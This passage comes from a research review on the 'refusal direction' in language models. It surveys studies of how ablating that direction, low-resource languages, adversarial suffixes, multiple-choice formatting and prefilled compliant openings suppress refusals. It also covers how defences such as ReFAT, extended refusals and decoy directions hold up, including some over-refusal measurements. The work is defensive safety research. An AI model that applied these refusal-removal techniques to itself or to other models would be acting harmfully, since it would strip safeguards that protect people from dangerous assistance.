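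This result could still be consistent with that of Zhao and colleagues, who found that the signal usually survived suffixes, because a signal can weaken a good deal and still be positive. The two groups may also have measured partly different signals. Because activations around the end of a request can encode refusal, Ball and colleagues repeated their analysis with a direction averaged over the whole request. The reductions were then smaller in every model except MPT, so some of what they first measured as harmfulness was probably refusal.

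### The same direction in other languages

Models often answer a harmful request in one language after refusing it in another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that languages share a refusal direction, so the reason isn't that each language has its own and safety training in English leaves the others undeveloped.

Researchers machine-translated the prompts from the 2024 work into 13 languages and tested several families of models on 572 harmful prompts per language. Ablating the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance in the other languages. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had a similar effect in three models, where compliance approached or exceeded 90% in the languages with reliable safety training. The directions from different languages were also nearly parallel.

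Adding a refusal direction helped less in Yoruba than in the other languages, and the models already complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the English direction cut compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues proposed that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, so the refusal signal is weaker even though its direction is the same. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the two groups are compact and far apart. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B without any intervention.

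| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

English fits the explanation, but the other languages don't fit it closely. German had the lowest silhouette score and almost as little compliance as English, while Yoruba had the second-highest score and by far the most compliance. The researchers attribute Yoruba's score to harmful prompts that form a compact group but aren't well separated from the harmless ones. If so, the silhouette score isn't a good measure of what matters for refusal.

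In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) looked more directly at whether harmful requests produce enough of a refusal signal. They paired 385 harmful prompts with harmless versions of similar wording and length, and tested three models in 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by how much training data exists for each. They also altered the language in four ways, which brought the benchmark to 55,440 prompts.

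When the researchers only translated the prompts, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in the top tier and over 70% in the bottom two tiers. The other alterations also weakened refusals, though their effects depended partly on a language's writing system.

The team then trained linear classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts by their activations. It scored each classifier by the chance that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores were at least 0.85 in the top three tiers, but those for Yoruba and Zulu, in the lowest tier, fell close to 0.5 in late layers.

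Ifebi and colleagues inferred two kinds of failure. In the third tier, which includes Hindi and Turkish, the activations carried information about harm but often didn't extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In the lowest tier, the harm signal largely disappeared. In both cases the refusal mechanism was intact but received too little input. The team fitted five refusal directions in each model, and only the first carried over well to other languages.

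The evidence for the second kind is stronger. If a trained classifier can't detect harmfulness from the activations, the model probably can't use that information. A successful classifier is weaker evidence, because it may use information that doesn't affect the model's decision. The team trained its classifiers at the last marker, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal matters more than harmfulness. The team also didn't test the explanation by changing the activations.

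The failure rates also overstate the danger in languages that a model handles poorly. The benchmark counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak. Its coherence check covered a reply's language, length and characters, but not whether it addressed the request. A model that can't recognize a harmful request in Zulu may also be unable to answer it usefully.

### What multiple-choice hazard tests measure

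Researchers have also used the refusal direction to check whether a safety evaluation measures refusal at all. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B each question in its original multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form.

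Llama refused in about 10% of its open-ended replies but almost never in the multiple-choice format. Its multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions it usually refused in open-ended form as on questions it never refused. The model therefore had the knowledge in both cases, and its multiple-choice score did not indicate which questions it would refuse.

The replies alone can't explain the jailbreak, because a model that has to answer with one letter can't apologize even if a refusal signal has formed. Epifantsev and colleagues therefore measured the cosine similarity between Llama's layer 11 activations and the refusal direction.

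| Prompts | Cosine similarity with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | about 0.34 |
| Open-ended questions that Llama usually refused | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| The same questions in multiple-choice form | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| Harmless reference prompts | about 0.03 |

The multiple-choice questions were close to the harmless prompts, which suggests that the refusal signal mostly never formed. The researchers traced this to the instruction to answer with a single letter. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the token that usually begins a refusal had a probability of about 0.5 when the answer options were included without this instruction. Adding the instruction lowered the probability to about 0.05.

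Choosing a letter also seems to compete with refusing, but the evidence is modest. When the researchers ablated the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of the refusal token rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads in the same layers had little effect. The correct letter still had a probability of about 0.64, so these heads explain only part of the suppression. In Qwen3, the similarities were close to zero in both formats, and ablating the heads didn't bring refusal back.

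WMDP was built to measure hazardous knowledge, and these results give no reason to doubt that it does. But a WMDP score is not evidence of how safely a model behaves, because a developer could strengthen or weaken the model's refusals without changing the score. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results alongside multiple-choice scores.

They also suggest measuring the gap in refusal-direction similarity between the two formats, but they don't yet propose it as a reporting standard. The values differ between models, and researchers have no agreed rule for choosing a layer. The choice of token also matters, and this study used the last token for Qwen3 but the fifth token from the end for Llama.

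## 2024 to 2026: safety training built on the refusal direction

If removing one direction stops most refusals, a chat model's safety training has a single weak point. Researchers soon developed a training method that removes the direction during fine-tuning while still training the model to refuse, so the model has to find other ways of recognizing a harmful request.

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues) described a method of this kind in September 2024, three months after the preprint by Arditi and colleagues. All four authors list Meta as an affiliation. Nanda later named a Meta paper on guarding against the technique as one of his favourite follow-ups, almost certainly this one.

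### Ablation as a substitute for jailbreaks

In adversarial training, developers attack a model during training so that it learns to behave well under attack. This requires a lot of computation, because finding a single adversarial suffix can take thousands of runs of the model. Yu and colleagues proposed removing the refusal direction instead, reasoning that jailbreak prompts change the activations in much the same way.

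The researchers tested the theory on four kinds of jailbreak, including adversarial suffixes and prompts that a second language model rewrites until they work. In all three models they studied, successful jailbreaks shifted the activations away from the refusal direction far more than expected by chance. When they reset the activations' component along that direction to its average for plain harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working.

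The reset is weaker evidence than it seems. Raising the component along the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, such as ones about yoga, so it would probably stop most jailbreaks regardless of how they worked.

The team also checked whether the refusal direction is close to the most damaging possible change to the activations. They compared it with 99 random vectors of the same length, and the direction from the last few layers ranked among the most damaging. But random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions mostly have little to do with refusal, so a vector found by deliberate search would have been a harder comparison.

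### The training loop

The training data consist of harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. On about half of the harmful examples, the researchers subtract the refusal direction from the activations while the model processes the request. Training then minimizes

*L* = −*p* · E[log P(*y* | *x*, *H* − *R*)] − (1 − *p*) · E[log P(*y* | *x*, *H*)] − E[log P(*y*′ | *x*′)].

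*x* is a harmful request and *y* its refusal, while *x*′ is a harmless request and *y*′ its answer. *H* is the model's activations, *R* is the difference-in-means vectors at the affected layers, and E is an average over examples. The researchers subtract *R* on a share *p* of the harmful examples, and settled on *p* = 0.5. The first term trains the model to refuse harmful requests when *R* is subtracted, the second to refuse them when it isn't, and the third to keep answering harmless requests.

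Subtracting the whole difference in means moves the average activation for harmful requests to the average for harmless ones. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average component for harmful requests would fall from 7.8 to 2.8. The model therefore has to refuse a request that looks harmless along the direction it normally relies on.

The direction also changes as the weights change, so the team recomputes it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Otherwise, the refusal signal could shift to a new direction, and the model could do well in training while remaining just as fragile. After training, the model runs without the subtraction.

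### Results on three models

Yu and colleagues tested the method, which they call ReFAT, on 400 harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates (the share of replies rated harmful), averaged over three automatic judges. "Ordinary training" means training on the same data without subtracting the direction.

| Attack | Model | Original | Ordinary training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
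| Ablation | Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Ablation | Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| Adversarial suffix | Llama 3 8B | 27.1% | 28.3% | 13.3% |
| Adversarial suffix | Mistral 7B | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% |
| Adversarial suffix | Gemma 7B | 61.4% | 54.7% | 11.6% |
| Automated rewriting | Llama 3 8B | 29.9% | 29.1% | 11.5% |
| Automated rewriting | Mistral 7B | 69.7% | 43.4% | 21.8% |
| Automated rewriting | Gemma 7B | 38.4% | 29.5% | 8.8% |

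ReFAT's success against ablation is expected, since the models were trained against nearly the same intervention. ReFAT trains on no jailbreak prompts, yet it reduced the success of suffix and rewriting attacks much more than ordinary training did. This result supports the link between jailbreaks and the refusal direction better than the reset experiment does.

Other forms of adversarial training did about as well as ReFAT against some prompts. Latent adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to the residual stream, cut the success rate of suffix attacks on Llama 3 to 9.1%, lower than ReFAT's figure. Ablation still succeeded 45% of the time against that model.

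ReFAT needed much less computation than latent adversarial training or a method that searches for new suffixes throughout training. Relative to ordinary fine-tuning, ReFAT needed 1.5 times as many forward passes (runs of the model) and the same number of backward passes, which compute how to change the weights. Latent adversarial training needed 11 times as many of each. The suffix method needed 2,566 times as many forward passes and six times as many backward passes. Yu and colleagues describe ReFAT as needing 1,700 times less computation than the suffix method, but that ratio counts only forward passes. Counting both kinds, the ratio is about 1,000.

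ReFAT appeared to have little effect on over-refusal. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, Llama 3 answered 97.2% before ReFAT and 97.6% after it. Mistral fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, but ordinary training produced the same drop. However, the training data included 150 other XSTest prompts. On MMLU, the models refused at most six of 5,700 questions.

Some suffixes still worked when they pushed Llama 3 into answering in Italian or in very colloquial English. The team had computed the direction from ordinary English requests and suggested using more varied ones. The Italian cases fit the later evidence that the refusal signal is weaker outside English.

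In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to the model's reply. They remove the direction at random layers and token positions, and they sometimes start the reply with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model has to learn to stop partway through. They report about 95% lower attack success across four model families. Unlike Yu and colleagues, they compute the direction once, before training. They also tried updating it during training but found it too unstable to use.

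### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) changed the training replies rather than the activations. "Abliteration" is the popular name for the permanent weight edit based on ablation. The researchers suspected that abliteration works so well because ordinary refusals are short and formulaic, so the model can produce all of them from one concentrated signal.

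The team had GPT-4o write longer refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts. Each reply opens with a neutral overview of the topic, then declines, then explains why the request is unethical. For instance, the reply to a question about how to fake an email address for a phishing attack first describes what email spoofing is. The team added 5,711 harmless examples, fine-tuned three small models on the mixture and tested them on 550 harmful questions. The table shows the share of questions the models refused.

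| Model | Original | Original, after the edit | Extended refusals | Extended refusals, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 96.7% |

The training lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. The weight edit then did more damage to the extended-refusal models than to the originals. Llama 2 lost another 4.6 points on MMLU, and only 89% of its replies were still coherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has become entangled with the model's other abilities, so that nobody can remove it without damaging them.

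Their other evidence for a spread-out signal is less convincing. The edit reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts by a smaller proportion in the extended-refusal models. In Llama 2, the distance fell from 112 to 83 in the original model and from 75 to 61 in the extended-refusal version. But after the edit, the extended-refusal version had the smaller distance and still refused far more often, so the distance can't explain why it kept refusing.

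Another possible explanation is timing. An extended-refusal model begins with a topic overview, so it isn't yet about to decline just after the request. A direction measured at that point may have more to do with starting an overview than with refusing. The signal that leads to the refusal could be as concentrated as before but form later. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

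The test was also narrow, covering three models of at most 7 billion parameters and one type of attack, and it did not measure over-refusal. The scoring may have made the edited models look better than they were, because the judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, and a nonsensical reply would count as safe. Abu Shairah and colleagues acknowledge that the longer replies may annoy users.

### Hiding the direction

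By 2026 several researchers were trying to stop attackers from finding the direction. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) replaces the activations that lead to refusal with random substitutes and adjusts later parts of the model to read them correctly. After the weight edit, refusal scores were 2.16 points higher with the defence than without it on Llama 3 8B, and 14.70 points higher on Gemma 2 9B. The defence also reduced Gemma's usefulness more than Llama's.

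Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, edit a few neurons that normally contribute little so that, on harmful prompts, those neurons write a large decoy signal at right angles to the refusal direction. Anyone who compares average activations then finds mostly the decoy, and removing it leaves refusal largely in place. The edit takes about two minutes on one GPU and kept the success rate of standard ablation below 10% in six model families.

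Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, make the harmful and harmless activations overlap. For any candidate direction, they measure

*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² / (*v*₁ + *v*₂),

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average components for harmful and harmless prompts and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances. Training reduces *d* along the difference in means, while other terms in the loss keep the model's refusals and ordinary answers the same. Dividing by the variances matters, because otherwise the model could lower the score just by shrinking all its activations. If training succeeds, the model still tells harmful requests from harmless ones, but it does so in some way that the difference in means barely captures.

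### What happened when other researchers tested ReFAT

Muhamed and colleagues compared their decoys with ReFAT on six models. They used the published version for Llama 3 and trained the other five themselves. Quality is a conversation score out of 10, measured without any attack.

| Model | Ablation success, undefended | Ablation success, ReFAT | Quality, undefended | Quality, ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
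| Llama 3 8B | 85.1% | 4.4% | 7.89 | 7.37 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 84.9% | 0.0% | 7.92 | 6.60 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7% | 8.4% | 6.78 | 6.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.5% | 7.4% | 8.35 | 7.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3% | 57.6% | 7.51 | 6.58 |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0% | 52.9% | 7.78 | 2.84 |

The main result held on four of the six models, with some loss of quality. On Mistral, ablation still succeeded 57.6% of the time, compared with 21.1% in the original paper, and GLM-4 became nearly useless. Muhamed and colleagues tried only three to five settings per model, so the method may need more careful tuning than they gave it.

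Their over-refusal results are harder to reconcile with the 2024 figures. The ReFAT version of Llama 3 answered only 60.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with the 97.6% that Yu and colleagues reported. The two groups used different judges and subsets of the prompts, but that seems unlikely to explain a 37-point gap. The ReFAT versions of Qwen3, Mistral and GLM-4 each answered more than 95%, so the problem wasn't general.

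ReFAT gave almost no protection against an automated search over many versions of the weight edit. The search succeeded on 88.7% of requests with the undefended Llama 3 and 85.3% with the ReFAT version. The success rate fell to 18% with the decoys and 1.3% with RepBend, another trained defence.

Brugere and colleagues tested seven defences on eight models with five attacks. They gave each model an overall score by multiplying its average safety under attack, its worst score for coherence, directness or over-refusal, and the share of its MMLU accuracy that it kept. ReFAT gave five of the eight models a lower overall score than no defence. On Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced harm under ablation only from 0.80 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the testers supplied a compliant opening for the reply, harm was higher with ReFAT (0.53) than without it (0.10). Yu and colleagues had seen the reverse in Llama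 3, which sometimes began a reply playfully under ablation and then declined.

The combined score does guard against a real problem. Truong's method achieved very low harm on Gemma 2 2B, but only 17% of the model's replies addressed the question.

Both sets of tests were run by researchers who had developed a competing defence, and each group's own defence did well. Brugere and colleagues ran every method with its published default settings, which may not suit ReFAT on models its developers never tried. Their own method trains against supplied openings, one of the five attacks, and none of the other defences includes equivalent training. The prompts used to estimate the direction in the attacks also largely overlapped with their method's training prompts, although the method gave similar protection in a further test with separate prompts. ReFAT's poor results are still hard to dismiss, because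 both groups found models on which it failed against plain ablation.

### Adjusting refusals instead of strengthening them

In 2024, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues computed a vector from harmless prompts that a model wrongly refuses, and ablated it to reduce over-refusal. This vector can overlap with the refusal direction, since the model refuses both these prompts and harmful ones. Ablating the shared part would have weakened refusals of harmful requests too, so they removed it from the vector first.

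The method is limited by how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. If a model represents "how do I kill a process?" the same way as a question about killing a person, removing the shared part leaves nothing useful to ablate.

Muhamed and colleagues used a similar repair because their decoys had made Llama 3 slightly too cautious. Ablating an over-refusal direction raised the share of XSTest prompts the model answered from 91.6% to 99.2%, and direct harmful requests still almost never succeeded. The success rate of the automated weight-edit search rose from 18.0% to 22.3%, so the repair may have weakened the defence a little. These figures come from a single model.

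In 2024, Lee and colleagues introduced conditional activation steering, which makes a model refuse only certain kinds of prompts. Adding a refusal vector regardless of the prompt makes a model refuse nearly everything. Their method uses a second vector to represent a condition, such as a prompt that contains hate speech. While the model reads a prompt, software compares the model's activations with this condition vector and adds the refusal vector only if they are similar enough. An operator can then change what the model refuses without retraining it.

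The operator has to set the similarity threshold. A strict threshold misses harmful prompts that are worded unusually, and a loose one brings back over-refusal. The rule is in the software that runs the model and doesn't change the weights, so it suits a company hosting its own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it.

### From refusal to character traits

*Persona Vectors* (2025), which Arditi coauthored, applies difference in means to traits such as sycophancy, malice and a tendency to invent facts. The vector for a trait is the model's average activation on replies that show the trait minus its average on replies that don't. As with refusal, adding the vector makes the trait stronger.

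The vectors are also useful during training. Fine-tuning can strengthen an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy when many of the training replies flatter the user. Developers can counter this by adding the sycophancy vector to the activations while fine-tuning the model on those replies. The vector already makes the model flattering enough to fit the data, so fitting it requires less change to the weights in that direction. When the developers stop adding the vector, most of the flattery should disappear.

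ReFAT does the reverse for a behaviour that developers want to keep. It removes the refusal direction during training, which makes it harder for the model to produce the refusals in the data, and the weights change to compensate.

Other researchers have ablated unwanted concepts during fine-tuning to keep a model from learning to use them, whereas ablation in ReFAT makes the model learn a behaviour more thoroughly. The training data probably explain the difference. ReFAT's data require a refusal every time, so the model has to learn to refuse without the ablated direction. A model that can fit its data without the ablated concept doesn't have to relearn that concept and may learn something else. If this is right, ablating an unwanted trait could strengthen it when the model can't reproduce the training replies without that trait.

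### Open weights and adoption by developers

No major developer appears to have said publicly that it trains its released models against removal of the refusal direction. Yu did the ReFAT work during an internship at Meta, but the paper doesn't say that Meta has used the method in any Llama release. Nanda wrote that the refusal paper inspired at least some research within all the frontier labs, but we can't infer from this what the labs do to the models they release.

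It matters whether developers adopt these defenses, because other people can do little once a model is released. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has only the defended weights. If the developer has already published an undefended version, anyone who wants a model without refusals can start from that one.

No published defence, even one applied before a model's release, has held up against a persistent attacker. Muhamed and colleagues tested four defences on Llama 3 8B against a simulated attacker that measured the refusal direction again after each removal, up to eight times. At its most successful, the attacker got harmful replies to 58% of requests with RepBend, 60% with ReFAT, 65% with the decoys and 75% with Circuit Breakers. After eight rounds, the quality of the models' writing had fallen to about 6 out of 10 for three of the defences and 4 for ReFAT.

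These experiments also leave out further fine-tuning, the oldest way of undoing safety training. Xie, Muhamed, Brugere and their colleagues all exclude such attacks, and neither Yu's nor Abu Shairah's team tested them. A defence against the weight edit could still deter people who choose the edit for convenience, but not someone willing to fine-tune the defended model and share the copy.

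## 2025 and 2026: tests of the single-direction claim

Several of the defences work by making refusal depend on more than one direction. Whether this is already true of an ordinary chat model depends on which of at least three claims "single direction" refers to. The control claim is that changing one direction is enough to start or stop refusals. The storage claim is that the model represents all its decisions to refuse along one direction. The uniqueness claim is that no other direction would also work.

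Arditi and colleagues found one direction that controlled whether a model refused harmful requests, but they didn't rule out others. A single direction can control every kind of refusal even if each kind also has its own mechanism, and another direction may have the same effect.

### Searching for other directions

Difference in means gives only one vector for each layer and position, so it is a poor way to look for other refusal directions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched by gradient descent instead. They started with a random direction and adjusted it until adding it induced refusals and ablating it removed them, with little effect on replies to harmless requests.

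In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating these directions was about as effective as ablating the difference in means and did less damage. Ablating the difference in means lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimized direction lowered it to 56.7. Across seven models, the drop was on average 40% smaller with the optimized direction. So part of the TruthfulQA loss in 2024 probably came from an imprecise direction rather than from the loss of refusal itself.

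The team then searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal, which it called concept cones. A cone of *N* dimensions consists of every vector

*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ, with every *λ* ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

where the *b*'s are *N* vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. In two dimensions, this is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. In three, it is like the corner of a room, where the arrows run along the edges and the cone contains every line from the corner into the room. The weights can't be negative because moving backwards along one of the arrows could weaken refusal instead of strengthening it.

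Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of the sampled directions failed as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their larger residual streams can hold more separate directions. The residual stream has 1,536 dimensions in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter one.

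These results contradict the uniqueness claim but support the control claim, since each direction in a cone can control refusal on its own. Any cone of two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, so the number of dimensions is more informative, and five is still very few out of 5,120.

### Why right angles don't guarantee independence

Ablating r̂ leaves perpendicular components unchanged only at the point of ablation. Later layers compute new values from the altered activations, and those values can differ along any direction. The 2024 ablation results therefore do not rule out a strong backup direction at right angles to r̂, although they seemed to.

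Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means. When they ablated either direction, the activations in later layers also became less similar to the other. A perpendicular backup could therefore exist, and ablating r̂ could suppress it indirectly.

The team proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions *a* and *b* pass if, at every layer,

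cos(*x*, *a*) = cos(*x*₋*b*, *a*) and cos(*x*, *b*) = cos(*x*₋*a*, *b*),

where *x* is the normal activation, *x*₋*b* is the activation when *b* has been ablated throughout the model, and *x*₋*a* is the same for *a*. In words, removing either direction must not change how strongly the other one appears. The search can only approximate this, so it penalizes any change at the last token.

Even with this constraint, the researchers found several directions in each model that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of one another. Ablating any of them stopped refusals far more often than ablating a random vector, but each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating them together worked better than ablating them one at a time, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different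 layers did not produce a similar gain. This is the team's best evidence that the independent directions belong to different mechanisms.

A search of this kind could still find directions that affect refusal when a researcher changes them but play no part in ordinary use. The team therefore tested whether a prompt alone could move the activations along one of its independent directions. It trained adversarial suffixes to suppress the strongest one, and the suffixes succeeded as jailbreaks 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did. The suffixes show that a prompt can suppress the direction, but they are weaker evidence that this suppression caused the jailbreaks, because the team also trained them to produce a compliant reply.

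Wollschläger and colleagues optimized every direction towards the same example replies, which they had produced with the difference-in-means direction. They also acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. There may be more refusal directions than they found.

### What pictures of activations can show

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues argued in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (2025) that refusal isn't linear. They recorded the activations of six small models on harmful and harmless prompts. They then compressed these activations with principal component analysis, which is linear, and with t-SNE and UMAP, which can bend and stretch the space to keep neighbouring points together.

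The researchers scored how well each compressed version separated the two kinds of prompt, on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation. The best scores were −0.40 to −0.51 with principal component analysis and −0.65 to −0.89 with UMAP. Some plots also showed smaller clusters among the harmful prompts. The layer with the clearest separation varied by model family, from the first few layers in Qwen2 to much later ones in Llama 3.2.

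These scores, like the plots in the April 2024 post, measure only how well a model separates harmful from harmless prompts, so they provide little evidence about whether one direction controls refusal.

Even an accurate picture of a curved, clustered pattern would be compatible with the control claim. Suppose prompts about fraud, weapons and harassment form three separate clusters, and the activations in all three have a large component along r̂. Ablating r̂ could still stop every refusal. The researchers made no interventions, so their results don't challenge the control claim. An intervention could have challenged it by showing, for example, that refusals survive ablation or that they depend on some curved feature when the component along r̂ stays fixed.

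*Refusal Steering* (2025) makes a weaker version of the same argument. It finds that the entries of a steering vector for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model decline gradually in size, with no sharp drop after the first few, and infers that refusal is spread over many dimensions. But a single direction can have many sizeable entries, just as the vector (0.6, 0.8) has two. Few directions lie along a single coordinate axis, so we would expect a gradual decline whether or not refusal is a single direction.

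### Eleven kinds of refusal

The 2024 experiments covered only refusals of harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, compared 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Four others cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a human being. The last comes from XSTest, which tests for over-refusal.

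The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each category. In Gemma, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, but the similarity was 0.92 for hate speech and crime and 0.13 for incomplete requests and general safety. Sampling error can't explain such gaps, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had average similarities above 0.95.

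Topic doesn't seem to explain them either. Each category included prompts on many subjects, and all 11 included some on politics and law. The team also rewrote the prompts used to derive a direction so that they invited a different kind of refusal on the same topic. Four of the six rewrites shifted the reasons Gemma gave. The clearest shift was from safety to inability, with replies citing inability rising from 6 to 26 out of 50. However, the team compared the results with the unsteered model, not the original direction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewriting.

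A cosine similarity of 0.5 between two categories' directions may be only weak evidence that the categories share a refusal signal. Nearly all the directions run from the same average for harmless prompts to the average for one category. If two category averages are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average, the three points form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Testing for a shared signal therefore requires interventions.

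Joad and colleagues added each direction to the activations and tested the models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At high strength, nearly every direction made the models refuse nearly everything. The table shows some of the results for Gemma, which refused at least 94% of harmful prompts in every case.

| Source of the direction | Similarity to the crime direction | Harmless prompts refused, lower strength | Harmless prompts refused, high strength |
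|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 100% | 100% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.48 | 69% | 96% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 0.41 | 66% | 97% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.40 | 47% | 88% |

The team describes the trade-offs between wanted and unwanted refusals as nearly identical, which they must be once a model refuses everything. In an appendix, the team acknowledges that the directions remain distinguishable at moderate strength. Some of the difference depends only on how strongly the researchers apply each direction. At a still lower strength, the crime direction made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful and 66% of harmless prompts, a trade-off close to those in the middle of the table. One clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in another model, Qwen, where it had almost no effect on how often the model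 refused.

The kind of refusal did vary. When the researchers steered Gemma with the direction for incomplete requests and asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it couldn't understand the question. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, all the sampled refusals from Gemma cited its nature or its inability to act. The pattern was less consistent in Llama and Qwen, where that same direction most often led to refusals on safety grounds.

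### Why addition carries over better than ablation

By contrast, when the team ablated a direction based on safety prompts, Gemma refused at most 15% of the previously refused prompts in the safety categories and the XSTest category, but still refused 34% to 45% in the other four categories. The 11 directions based on single categories did even worse, and none stopped more than about 14% of Gemma's refusals when tested on previously refused prompts of every kind.

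Simple geometry may explain much of the contrast. Suppose two refusal directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4. Adding a vector of length 1 along the first also adds 0.4 along the second, so a vector of length 2.5 adds a full unit. Ablation can't be scaled up in this way, and removing the first direction leaves √(1 − 0.4²), or about 92%, of a signal along the second. A researcher can therefore induce refusal with any of several overlapping directions without being able to remove it by ablating any one of them.

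The study therefore weakens the claim that refusal is stored in a single direction, since the model represents different reasons for declining along different directions, and the choice of direction affects what the model says. It supports the claim that a single direction can induce refusal. A single direction also removes refusal well on harmful requests, but not on every kind of request. The most effective one the team found for Gemma stopped 97% of refusals in the safety and XSTest categories, but only 41% in the other four.

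Joad and colleagues argue that all the categories share a core of refusal features. In the main text, they report that a direction mixed from all 11 categories stopped 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. In their appendix, however, plain mixtures stopped only 35% to 46% on average, and the 87% figure matches the result for a direction computed from a single safety dataset. The choice of example prompts evidently matters a great deal, so it is harder to tell whether a category's direction fails because refusals differ or because the examples were poor.

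The team also used sparse autoencoders to look for features shared across categories. For each category, it listed the 1,000 features most specific to refused prompts. It reports that 878 to 893 features appeared on all 11 lists, depending on the layer. That can't be right, because the paper's own pairwise comparison shows that two of the lists have only 731 features in common. The overlap is still large, but lists this long may contain many features that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. The features found in only a few categories are easier to interpret, and include features for crime instructions and for transcribing audio.

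Over-refusal may be further from the main direction than the XSTest category suggests, because the team computed that category's direction from the test's harmful prompts. When the team separately compared harmless prompts that Gemma refused with harmless prompts that it answered, the resulting direction had an average similarity of only about 0.1 with the main one. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also finds only partial alignment, and reports that activations vary along more dimensions during over-refusal than during refusals of harmful requests. Some of that variation could come from the prompts' topics, but both studies suggest that fixing over-refusal requires its own direction, and perhaps several.

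### Models that reason before they answer

Arditi and colleagues had suggested that one signal near the start of a reply could trigger a whole refusal. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its final answer, so hundreds of words may come between that signal and the decision whether to refuse.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested whether the text itself helps maintain a refusal. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They computed refusal directions by difference in means, subtracted them from the activations, and varied what happened to the chain of thought.

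| Refusal direction subtracted? | Chain of thought | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% to 43% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew during steering | 94% |
| No | Copied from a steered run | 48% |

The range in the second row covers two directions, one measured after the request and one after the reasoning. The other steering rows use the one measured after the request. All these results are the best across the layers the team tried.

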